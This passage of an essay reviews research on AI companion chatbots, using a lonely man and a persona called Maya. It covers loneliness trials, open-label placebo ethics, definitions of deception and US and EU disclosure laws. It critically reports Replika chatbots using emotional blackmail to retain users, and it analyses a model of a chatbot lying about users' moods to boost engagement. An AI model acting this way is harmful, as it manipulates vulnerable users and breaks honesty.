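Ophir and colleagues also criticise the control group, because Fang and colleagues mainly compared personal topics with a free choice of topic, which let people talk about personal matters too. Impersonal topics would be a better placebo, since those participants used the same chatbot without the supposed active ingredient, personal conversation. Ophir and colleagues reject a waiting list as a control because it could not separate the effect of emotional conversation from the effect of using a chatbot. They are right if the question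 is what emotional conversation adds. But someone deciding whether to offer Maya also needs to know what happens to people without it, which a waiting list would help show.

They conclude that the trial's main message should be the average drop in participants' loneliness. That conclusion is flawed because the trial, like Park and Covi's study of sugar pills, had no untreated group. They do accept that the trial's limitations make it equally poor evidence of safety.

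Randomly assigning topics gives a fairer test. People told to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people with a free choice, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Neither difference was clear once the analysis allowed a topic's effect to vary with time spent. Still, the loneliness result is in the same direction as the small disadvantage of emotional conversations in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

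*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with a matching design, in which emotional support made up 43% of conversations among people assigned to personal topics and about 10% among people with a free choice. It concludes that this support is better only for people who choose it, but that it shifts people's preferences even when they don't. The man chose Maya, so trials that assign people to confide in a chatbot may underestimate how much he benefits. But people who choose a companion differ from people who don't, so it is harder to attribute their results to the companion.

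### AI compared with no AI

Few longer trials have included a randomly assigned group without a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

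Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 users to stop for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access with a browser extension.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. People in this group also met others in person more often (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10), but their mood and wider well-being did not measurably change. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

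Only about 3% of the conversations that the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The result therefore suggests that AI can reduce human contact even when people mostly use it for things other than companionship. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI, such as recipes. If Maya tells the man how long to roast a chicken, he has one less reason to ring his sister.

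The effects are small, and the trial shares the main weakness of open-label placebo trials. People knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and may have expected it to do them good. The control group gave up AI for one day to reduce this problem, but such a short ban does little to hide which group someone is in. More of the control group (26%) than the two-week group (14%) missed the final survey. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which probably excluded some of those most attached to it.

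### A year of surveys

Evidence on use over a year comes from surveys, in which people choose how much they talk to an AI. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in *Psychological Science* by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months.

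People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. With a broader measure of social connection, only the first link appeared, so the evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as breakups and house moves, but gradually worsening depression could still produce both links. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

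In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. More intensive users reported higher well-being. But people who used the platform mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or confided a lot.

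People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the characters for companionship. Having a small social circle mattered about as much to the well-being of these users as it did to everyone else's. If the characters made up for missing friends, it should have mattered less.

Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* overstates the study's evidence when it reports that users with few friends "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they could not measure whether anyone's loneliness changed. People may have gone to Character.AI because they were already unhappy.

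Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged reported lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person accounted for much of the link.

This fits the idea that AI companions displace human contact, but the timing of the questions makes it weak evidence. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with chatbot use and well-being, so the results would look much the same if unhappy people saw less of their friends and filled the time with Character.AI. Engagement in the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. The estimated effect on well-being through reduced human contact was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations, and nearly two-thirds of the original participants were missing.

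The randomised trial by Zhao and colleagues is therefore better evidence of displacement than the surveys of companion users, even though it tested the less relevant kind of use.

### Chatbots built as treatment

None of these systems was designed to treat anyone. Kirk and colleagues limit their conclusions to general-purpose AI that people use for emotional support, and exclude AI trained for therapy. Zhang and colleagues note that therapy-oriented chatbots can produce good outcomes when designed for psychological support.

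In the best-known trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either four weeks with the chatbot or a place on a waiting list. The people who used it knew it was a chatbot, and their symptoms improved more than those of the people who waited.

Differences in participants probably explain part of the contrast with companions. As with open-label placebos, people with symptoms have more room to improve than healthy people. Kirk and colleagues recruited from the general population, so many of their participants may have had little distress for an AI to relieve.

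A therapeutic chatbot can also teach skills that people can use without the app. Someone who learns to reconsider why a friend hasn't replied can do it alone the next time, whereas someone who only receives comfort has to come back for more. This would explain why Jessie's effect had to start afresh each day. Treatment also has a goal and usually an end, but a companion's provider may prefer that people keep using it indefinitely, with no goal.

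Trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list include any open-label placebo effect in the chatbot's measured benefit, because people given the chatbot have a reason to expect improvement and people on the waiting list know they are missing out. The main comparison in the trial by Kirk and colleagues removes most of that effect, because everyone had an AI to talk to. To measure how much the techniques themselves contribute, researchers would have to give similar patients either a therapeutic chatbot or an equally warm companion, and introduce both in equally encouraging terms.

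### The same gap in placebo research

Placebo trials provide little evidence about lasting benefit either. Most open-label trials lasted only days or weeks, so a four-week trial with an AI is long by comparison. The effect of the salt-water injection on back pain faded over the following year.

Placebo researchers often measure outcomes over a longer period than chatbot researchers do. Patients with irritable bowel syndrome reported on their symptoms over the past week, and hair cortisol reflects a month, whereas Jessie's users rated their loneliness minutes after the conversation ended. The evidence for relief that lasts from day to day is therefore better for open-label placebos than for AI companions, though this applies only while people keep taking the placebos.

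The 0.01 from the parallel studies by Kirk and colleagues is not fairly comparable to the placebo average of 0.35, so the gap is not good evidence that placebos work better than conversation. Most placebo trials target a particular complaint, such as pain or test anxiety, and measure that complaint. Kirk and colleagues measured general health in people who had not come for help with anything. A fair comparison would give lonely people a persona, an open-label placebo or neither, and measure loneliness in all of them.

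### Who gains and who loses

People who want company for an evening can probably get some from an AI persona. Randomised studies support a brief lift in mood or fall in loneliness, although they don't show that Maya would help more than a good film. For the average adult, a month of short conversations probably does little to help or harm emotional health, and the large trial by Kirk and colleagues makes it unlikely that a persona's warmth has a big effect. People with symptoms of depression or anxiety may gain more from a chatbot designed to treat them, but comparing it with a waiting list can't show how much of that gain comes from its design.

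The people most likely to end up worse off are those with few friends who use an AI mainly for companionship and tell it a great deal. The evidence for this is all observational, so they may already have been worse off before they started. How long someone has used AI may matter more than how many minutes a day they spend on it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer became less lonely when they stopped using it, relative to the control group, while the amount of daily use made no difference to the effect. Those people also differed in other ways, so the finding is worth following up but doesn't justify putting a time limit on Maya.

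None of the trials was made up of people like the man, who is lonely, chose his companion and has used it for months. Fang and colleagues' participants were moderately lonely on average, and most had never used a companion chatbot. A small average effect could also hide a real benefit for some lonely people and real harm to others.

Rare harm is even harder to detect. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm during conversations, and people used it only for technical problems. But even if none of the 1,996 people who started the month of conversations was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 670. At that rate, a provider with a million users would have about 1,500 serious cases.

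## Judging whether anyone is still deceived

The man knows that Maya is an AI system, but he may still believe that it thinks about him while he is at work. Some critics see a similar problem with open-label placebos. Patients learn that the pills are placebos, but may leave with false beliefs about why they should help.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

On the traditional definition, you lie when you tell another person something you believe to be false and intend them to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses many rival definitions, but under most of them a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it. Deception, however, has to succeed, since you deceive someone when you intentionally cause them to believe something you know or believe to be false.

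You can deceive people without saying anything false, or anything at all. An unmarried person can do it by wearing a wedding ring. *Deceit and Transparency in Placebo Research* (Justman, 2013) describes a study in which researchers caused patients pain with a rectal balloon, then gave them an inert gel and called it "known to significantly reduce pain in some patients". This was true, because an earlier study had found that such a gel reduced pain, but the researchers wanted the patients to believe it was a drug. Philosophers call this paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

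Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deceive by accident. Colgrove, in *Deception, Intention, and Clinical Practice*, argues that nobody can. He imagines a patient with diabetes who believes that any doctor who tells him to monitor his blood sugar must be a pawn of the drug companies. His doctor gives him this sound advice and so strengthens his false belief, but it would be absurd to say that she deceived him. Philosophers who agree with Colgrove often use "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not.

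A company can lie about Maya, for instance by advertising that Maya loves its users when nobody at the company believes so. A designer can deceive users without stating anything, by giving Maya a catch in its voice so that they think it is moved. It is much less clear whether Maya itself could lie, because lying requires beliefs and intentions, and philosophers dispute whether AI systems have any. But Maya can certainly mislead users. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) goes further and counts a system as deceptive if it can systematically induce false beliefs, whether or not it has goals. The report also has a section on "deceptive anthropomorphism", which is human-like design or speech that gives users false beliefs about what a system is, feels or does.

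I think a persona should be judged more by its effect on beliefs than by anyone's intentions. Outsiders can rarely find out what a company intended, and the man is no better off if the company misled him by accident. However, Colgrove's patient shows that a test based on effects needs a limit. Some people think chatbots are conscious before they try one, and Maya didn't cause that belief. Placebo researchers solve a similar problem by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. By the same reasoning, a persona misleads people if its users hold a false belief more often than they would with a plainer persona. If a provider learns this and keeps the misleading feature because it brings people back, it can no longer call the result accidental.

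### Whether open-label placebos are honest

Blease and colleagues argue that open-label placebos can meet the requirements of informed consent. Informed consent requires that patients know what they are taking, get a fair account of its likely effects and be free to refuse it.

Telling patients that a pill is inert doesn't guarantee that they believe it. Justman points out that six of the 14 patients who completed Park and Covi's trial thought the pills contained medication, even though the doctors had told them otherwise. Kaptchuk's patients mostly did believe what they were told, so it is possible to run a trial without deceiving most patients, but researchers have to check what patients believe.

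#### Borrowed results

Critics have mainly questioned whether the account of the benefits is fair. Park and Covi's script included the assurance that the pill "will help you as it has helped so many others". Justman objects that the others had taken disguised placebos, so the script used the results of deception to promote a treatment that was supposed to involve none. He sees the same fault in the 2010 trial, whose script cited "rigorous clinical testing" before anyone had compared open-label placebos with no treatment in a randomised trial.

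The objection was a good one in 2010 but has weakened since. A doctor can now cite trials in which patients with irritable bowel syndrome knew they were taking placebos and reported feeling better. The objection still applies to scripts that cite how well patients do on placebos in drug trials, unless the doctor adds that those patients knew they might be getting the drug.

Justman also objects that the 2010 script promised "self-healing", although the patients only felt better and their bowel condition did not heal. Fendel and colleagues have since strengthened this objection by finding no clear effect on objective outcomes. A script can avoid this objection by promising only symptom relief.

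A name can also undermine an accurate disclosure. In a study of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, some as young as six, the researchers truthfully told the children that a capsule was a placebo with no drug in it. But they also called it "Dose Extender," a name that suggested otherwise, and compared it to a booster for the children's medication.

#### Crediting the pill

Tresker and Louhiala (2026) argue in *Open-Label Placebos Are Deceptive and Should Not Be Used in Clinical Practice* that patients are still deceived, but now about the cause of any improvement. In their view, improvement comes from the whole encounter, including the ritual, the doctor's attention and the hope these raise, while doctors follow a script that attributes it to the pill. They also see a contradiction in telling patients that a pill is inert and that it can help, since an inert thing by definition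 has no therapeutic effect.

A pill can be called inert and still be said to help without contradiction, because "inert" describes what is in the pill and "can help" describes what may happen to people who take it. Similarly, a blank postcard from a friend might still cheer you up.

Tresker and Louhiala's point about the encounter is stronger. The script compares patients to Pavlov's dogs, which suggests that researchers know conditioning causes the effect. They don't know that, and in some experiments imagined pills worked as well as real ones. Whether the script deceives anyone depends partly on what the staff believe. A researcher who accepts the Pavlov explanation may be mistaken but is not deceiving anyone. Tresker and Louhiala think researchers in this field know perfectly well that the whole encounter matters. A researcher who knows this and still lets patients credit the pill is at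 least paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

This is a good reason to rewrite the script, but it doesn't show that open-label placebos must deceive. Tresker and Louhiala partly concede this when they say doctors could honestly offer the pills as sugar pills and explain that any benefit probably comes from the context. They would rather doctors skipped the pills and gave better care.

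Justman also suspects that care accounts for most of the benefit, but the untreated patients in the 2010 trial got the same care and fewer of them reported relief.

#### A bet

Hardman and Miller (2025), in *A worthwhile wager*, suggest that doctors offer an open-label placebo as a bet. Their fictional patient, James, has irritable bowel syndrome and has tried a muscle relaxant, peppermint oil and a low-dose antidepressant. None gave him enough relief without side effects. His doctor then offers him placebo pills, calls the idea "a bit out there", admits that it puzzles her too, and tells him he needn't believe in it. Hardman and Miller model the bet on Blaise Pascal's argument that we should bet on God's existence because we have eternal life to gain and nothing to lose.

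The bet makes sense only if the pills might work. The trials support this, at least for how patients feel, though the latest average effect for patients, 0.47, is smaller than the "medium to large effects" Hardman and Miller describe.

Trying the pills must also have few downsides. That is plausible for James, who has run out of standard treatments. Hardman and Miller compare the pills with the antidepressant, which has more side effects and which regulators have not approved for his condition. His doctor never mentions the lack of approval. The downsides would be greater for someone who took placebos instead of having a new symptom investigated.

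Finally, James has to be able to act as if the pills will work without believing it. People can do this for a while, but Pascal did not expect it to last. He told unbelievers to take holy water and have masses said because doing so would "naturally make you believe". This hardly matters for James, because he might come to believe that the pills help, which could well be true. A man who acts every evening as though Maya cares about him might come to believe that she does, with much less to support it.

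Hardman and Miller's doctor also tells James that the pills work by "triggering processes that are already there in your body", which is the claim critics object to. If nobody knows how the pills work, an honest bet should rest on the fact that people in trials felt better.

A bet on Maya has higher stakes because it takes up the man's time and perhaps his money, and he may see less of other people. His informed consent also wouldn't settle whether anyone should have offered him Maya. *More than consent for ethical open-label placebo research* argues that researchers must also consider which types of patient doctors have historically thought suitable for placebos. A health service that offered lonely people a chatbot because company was too expensive would raise the same concern, even if it was candid with them.

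### Four beliefs

Whether a placebo is honest depends on what patients believe about the pill and how it works. With a persona, at least four beliefs need checking.

| What the belief is about | A mistake the man could make | What "I am an AI" does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: is it human? | Maya is a woman typing in an office | Corrects it |
| Nature: does it feel? | Maya is sad when he is sad | Leaves it open, since he may think an AI can feel |
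| Relationship: does it care about me? | Maya would notice and mind if he stopped coming | Leaves it open |
| Purpose: whose interest does it serve? | Maya asks him to stay only for his own good | Leaves it open |

These beliefs can be true or false independently of each other. A dog isn't human, but it has feelings and may well care about its owner. A salesman is human and has feelings, but may not care about his customer. So the man can fully believe the AI label and still be wrong about the other three.

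*Identity.* *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (Marchegiani, 2024) argues that chatbots threaten users' autonomy when they don't disclose what they are. People who don't know what they are talking to can't properly decide whether to confide in it, and labeling the chatbot as an AI does remedy that.

Users who know that a chatbot is an AI may still be mistaken about its nature. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) cites recent surveys in which most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious, though they could hardly have thought it was a person. The paper also gives an example of a company both encouraging and disowning such beliefs. Replika's makers advertise their companion app as an "empathetic friend" that "cares", while a help page says that "Replika is not a sentient being". Both statements are on the company's website, but far more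 users will see the first.

A false belief about the relationship can change how people behave. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) cites another argument by Marchegiani, that users with false beliefs about a chatbot's human qualities may apply the wrong social rules to it, even when they know it is a chatbot. The man might stay up late because he thinks it would be rude to leave, or feel guilty about a week away.

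Users may still be deceived about a chatbot's purpose. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in the Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026) that designed empathy lulls users into thinking that a chatbot understands them and is on their side. Babel and colleagues cite reports that Replika chatbots used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and to sell upgrades. Because users can rarely see such aims, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion called Day and afterwards showed them the goal it had been given for each conversation, a kind of disclosure that few companies offer.

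### What Maya might say

Babel and colleagues sort systems into four levels by the human qualities they claim. A Level 0 system claims none. A Level 1 system has human-like features but keeps reminding people that it is a machine. A Level 2 system appears to have its own aims and doesn't correct people who infer more. A Level 3 system claims emotions, desires or a lasting self. Maya could therefore say that it is an AI in its first message and still reach Level 3 in its second. Which of a user's beliefs Maya affects depends on what it says in each line.

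The line "I missed you" reports a feeling that the man caused by staying away, so it concerns both the AI's nature and its relationship with him. If Maya's program does nothing between conversations, the line is false, because there was no time when the program could have missed him. The designer can check what the program does between conversations without knowing whether an AI can feel anything.

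A designer can defend a persona's "I missed you" as a pleasantry only if the user understands it that way. Similarly, a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" doesn't lie if both of them understand it to mean that she won't see him. A lonely man who comes back to the persona every evening has more reason than most to take "I missed you" literally.

*When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) examines AI claims of shared experience in support for people who look after a relative. Carers trust each other partly because they have lived through the same things, and an AI can copy their wording without having had the experience. Such a claim is false even if an AI persona like Maya has feelings, because it has never sat up all night with a sick parent.

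People who are worried about a friend often do something, such as ring him the next day. So when Maya tells the man "I'm worried about you," he may rely on Maya to get help if he stops answering. If he does, and the provider has no arrangement for that, he has been misled about what help he can expect, which is a more practical matter than whether Maya feels worried.

The AI persona Maya's message "I'm here for you" is true if it means that the app works at three in the morning, but it misleads a user who takes it as a promise, because the provider can change Maya or shut it down.

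When Maya asks a user, "Did your sister ever call back?", the question can't be a lie because it isn't a statement, but it can still deceive. It suggests that Maya has a record of what he said, which is true if the system stored it. It gives him little reason to think that Maya has been wondering about his sister all day, though he might still infer that.

Babel and colleagues are stricter. They object even to "I think" because, they argue, it hides the statistical calculations behind the reply. But in "I think she may be busy", the phrase mostly expresses uncertainty, and Maya would be less honest without it.

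They also allow an exception. In their example, a system trying to prevent a suicide might say "I will miss you if you die". Colgrove distinguishes whether an act is deceptive from whether it is right. Under that distinction, saving a life may justify the line without making it true. Few of Maya's conversations will involve such an emergency.

### The possibility that it does feel

Babel and colleagues call a machine's claim to be a self "an explicit lie" and say that machines cannot at present have emotions, but they say in a footnote that they are intentionally agnostic about AI sentience. These positions are inconsistent, because nobody can know that every AI claim of feeling is false without knowing whether an AI can feel.

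According to Peters, most experts think there is little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious, while some consider the evidence inconclusive. Neither position justifies complete certainty that Maya feels nothing, so a flat "I have no feelings" goes beyond what anyone has established, though it probably gives the man a more accurate picture than "I missed you" does.

One definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that you deceive someone if you intentionally cause them to believe something false that you do not believe to be true. You needn't believe it to be false. So a designer who has no opinion about AI consciousness risks deceiving people by having Maya claim feelings, since the claim may be false. Having Maya deny feelings carries the same kind of risk, but a smaller one, because few experts see any real evidence for consciousness in current systems.

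Maya's own statements add very little evidence either way about whether Maya has an inner life, because a designer can change them with a setting. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, steering made the same model more or less likely to claim feelings.

Companies can also use uncertainty about whether an AI has feelings as a sales technique. "Scientists can't rule out that I love you" may be true, but a company that used it to keep the man subscribed would be paltering, or misleading him with a true statement. Peters notes that companies may attract users and investors by expressing concern for the welfare of AI systems. Their concern could still be sincere, and a rule that every persona must deny having feelings would prevent them from describing a real uncertainty.

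This uncertainty affects only part of the test, not the questions of whether Maya has ever had a sick parent, whether its program runs between conversations, or who receives the man's subscription payments.

### Make-believe

An actor who says on stage that he is dying doesn't deceive the audience. Some philosophers think talking to a chatbot is similar. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, calls it a form of make-believe, in which the chatbot's words are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, build on the philosopher Kendall Walton's idea that works of fiction are props. A child can use a cup as a stethoscope when playing doctor, and a user can treat a chatbot's text as the words of a friend. The resulting feelings are real, although the user doesn't have to believe the friend exists.

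Users often describe their AI companions as a kind of fiction. A woman who had ChatGPT act as a boyfriend called Leo said "I don't actually believe he's real", but that his effects on her life were real. Another compared her chatbot to romance novels, which people enjoy while knowing they aren't true. The platform Character.AI tells users that "everything Characters say is made up". This view explains a user's relief without treating the user as deluded. *A fictionalist account of open-label placebo* (Hardman, 2024) explains these placebos in the same way, as treatments that patients pretend will work.

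If the man is playing such a game, "I missed you" is like a line in a play and deceives nobody. But this defence holds only if he is pretending and what Maya says stays within the fiction.

A user's own statements about a chatbot are weak evidence that he is pretending. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind a statement such as "my chatbot is conscious", including saying it to fit in, imagining it for fun, half-believing it, believing it and being deluded. Someone may also sincerely deny that a chatbot has feelings and then feel guilty for insulting it. So when Garofalo and Vecchione's interviewees began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real, they may have been right about their considered opinion but wrong about what they felt while using it. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) reports the same tension among users of Replika and ChatGPT, who formed deep attachments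 while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities.

Human-like presentation can also change people's beliefs even when they know they are dealing with an AI, which should not happen if they are only pretending. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) finds that short videos presenting language models as companions led people to credit the models with more emotional and cognitive capacities and, to some extent, affected how much people relied on them. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models strengthened people's belief that AI is conscious.

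*Technological folie à deux* (2025) notes that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes users more likely to adopt its claims. In one study, the chatbot's perceived intelligence predicted changes in people's beliefs better than its perceived consciousness did. A disclosed persona could therefore mislead people about facts just by seeming intelligent.

It is also hard to keep Maya's words within a fiction, because chatbot users bring their own lives into the story. If Maya tells the man that his sister takes him for granted, it is talking about his actual sister. The chatbot also adds to the story, as when Leo came to have two other lovers. In a novel such as *The Idiot*, by contrast, Dostoevsky fixed what happens to Prince Myshkin, and readers can't tell him about their lives. Tom Roberts, a philosopher quoted in the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots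 help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, thinks users know that little is at stake morally in these friendships, but warns that the same characters also give opinions on real news and politics.

Calling something fiction doesn't always make it honest. A novelist who intends readers to take a novel for a disguised true story is lying, at least by the traditional definition. Voinea and colleagues accept that chatbots are fictional characters but still hold companies responsible for foreseeable harm, partly because companies can monitor and change chatbots after release and partly because companies design them to blur fiction and reality. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) likewise concludes that fictionalism offers insight but doesn't resolve the ethical concerns.

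*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based* (2026) cites authors who argue that human-like chatbots can support users' autonomy, inclusion and recovery from trauma. The fiction defence is most convincing for people who set up a character themselves and can say which parts are invented. It is much less convincing in Maya's case, because the man wants help with his real life and has nothing to show him when the fiction ends.

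### Lies about the user

A persona can also mislead users about themselves. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) presents an in-progress economic model of a chatbot that profits from conversation and may lie about how its user is doing. For example, Maya could tell the man "You seem low tonight" on an evening when he is fine.

In the model, the user needs support with probability *p* and wants to talk only if he thinks the chance that he needs it is at least *x*. If he needs support on 30 evenings in 100 (*p* = 0.3) and his threshold is a half (*x* = 0.5), then without any message he would put the chance at 30% and never talk. The chatbot knows his state and sends him one of two messages, that he is in a bad state or that he is in a good one. The provider earns a point whenever the user talks. The user earns 1 − *x* for talking when he needs support, *x* for staying away when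 he doesn't, and nothing otherwise, so in this example each right choice earns him half a point.

The provider does best if the chatbot always tells the truth on bad evenings and lies on a certain share of good ones:

share of good evenings with a lie = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*) / *x*

With these numbers, the share is about 43%, or 30 of the 70 good evenings. The man hears that he is in a bad state on 60 evenings, and this is true on half of them, which is just often enough to persuade him to talk. If he heard any more lies, he would stop listening. A more sceptical user, with a higher threshold, would hear fewer lies.

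Over the 100 evenings, the man earns 15 points for talking when he needed to and 20 for the 40 good evenings on which he stayed away. His total of 35 is what he would have earned by never talking. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the chatbot can gain from deceiving users without making them worse off.

That conclusion depends on comparing the lying chatbot with silence. If the chatbot always told the truth, the man would talk on the 30 bad evenings, stay away on the 70 good ones and earn 50 points. He therefore loses 15 points because of the lies, or *p*(1 − *x*) per evening, which is all the benefit he could have had from the chatbot. Pahuja and colleagues miss this because they assume he would never talk to a truthful chatbot, although under their own rules he would talk whenever it told him he was in a bad state.

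Pahuja and colleagues then let users have some idea of how they feel. If the man judges his own state correctly 75% of the time, the chatbot can lie on only 10 good evenings instead of 30. It makes sense that people who know how they feel are harder to fool, but the published totals for this version don't follow from the formulas. The formula for engagement gives 20 conversations, while the strategy produces 40, on the 30 bad evenings and the 10 good ones when the chatbot lies. They also say that the user's payoff stays the same, but under this strategy it rises from 35 to 45.

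The model leaves out most of what makes Maya's case difficult. In the model, the chatbot reads moods perfectly, nobody becomes attached to it, and hearing that you seem low never makes you feel worse. Pahuja and colleagues acknowledge that users who discover the lies may lose trust, but their model doesn't include trust. An AI label would change nothing in the model, because the user already knows he is dealing with a chatbot.

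The least realistic assumption is that the user knows how often the chatbot lies. That knowledge limits the lying. If the man trusted Maya, it could tell him every evening that he seemed low, and he would talk on all 100 of them. He would earn 15 points, less than half of what he would earn without Maya.

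## Meeting disclosure rules and timing reminders

Depending on where the man lives, Maya's provider may have little choice about when to tell him that he is talking to an AI. New York law requires the provider to tell him every day he uses Maya, but California law might not require the provider to tell him at all.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count 12 US states with laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Tobey and his co-authors write that all 12 laws require providers to disclose clearly that users are communicating with an AI, but several make that duty conditional.

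### What the statutes require

New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), requires the provider to notify users at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is needed no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice must state that the user "is not communicating with a human". The rule covers adults and children, even when the companion is obviously an AI.

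California's SB 243, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. An adult who downloaded an app sold as an AI companion, and was shown an AI label as its first message, is hard to mislead. A provider who discloses voluntarily may therefore have no legal duty to do so. Providers must always tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot is AI, and by default must remind them every three hours to take a break.

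The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a notice at the start of every interaction, so someone who opens Maya six times a day would see six notices in Washington but could see just one in New York. Providers must also try to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or contradicting the notice. Tobey and colleagues single out Washington because its ban on claiming to be human covers users of all ages, but so does the ban in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Connecticut also lets providers replace repeated notices with a line of text that stays on the screen throughout.

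Oregon's law is closer to California's. According to the National Law Review, Oregon's general notice applies only if users would otherwise think the companion was human. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* adds a break reminder for minors every three hours.

| Law | When a notice is required | What it must convey | Repeats for adults | Repeats for minors | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
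| New York, section 1702 | Always | The user is not communicating with a human | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | November 5, 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | None | Every 3 hours, with advice to take a break | January 1, 2026 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Always | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | Every 3 hours | Every hour | January 1, 2027 |
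| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | If a reasonable user would think it human | The user is communicating with an AI companion | Every 3 hours, or a permanent line on screen | Every hour, or a permanent line on screen | January 1, 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | If users would think it human; always for known minors | The user is interacting with artificially generated output | None | Every 3 hours, with advice to take a break | January 1, 2027 |
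| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | Unless it is obvious | The user is interacting with an AI system | None | None | August 2, 2026, in the Act as adopted |

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island as requiring a reminder every three hours for all users, and California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon as requiring one only for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* differs on Georgia, listing an hourly interval for minors. A provider that reminds minors hourly would comply on either reading. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives July 1, 2027 as the effective date for the Idaho and Nebraska laws, later than the others in the table.

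Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. People must get this information by their first interaction, but the article doesn't require later reminders. Chinese regulators published stricter draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would have required a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use and extra reminders for users who seemed to be growing dependent. These details are from the draft, so a provider with users in China should work from the current text.

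A chatbot that offers emotional support may also fall under rules on mental health care. Tobey and colleagues list eight states, including Illinois, Utah and Tennessee, whose laws on mental health chatbots restrict claims that a chatbot is a professional or provides licensed care. Several laws on companion chatbots have similar restrictions, and Colorado's also covers claims to be a dietitian or an attorney. Under these rules, Maya can ask about the man's sister, but the provider can't advertise Maya as a therapist.

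### How many notices a user would see

Suppose someone talks to Maya without a break from eight in the evening until half past midnight. The provider would have to notify an adult in New York or Washington at eight and again by eleven. If it knew that a user in Washington was 15, it would have to notify her at eight and four more times by midnight. An adult in California might get no notices.

The man talks to Maya for perhaps half an hour at a time, so he would never see a reminder that appears every three hours. Neither would most participants in the trials of longer use, whose daily sessions were even shorter. The three-hour reminder affects only people who use a companion for much longer at a stretch. If the man lived in New York, however, he would see the opening notice about 365 times a year, so that notice would serve as his reminder.

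### The beliefs that a notice leaves alone

Four beliefs about a persona need checking: those about its identity, its nature, its relationship with the user and its purpose. The notices in the table address only identity.

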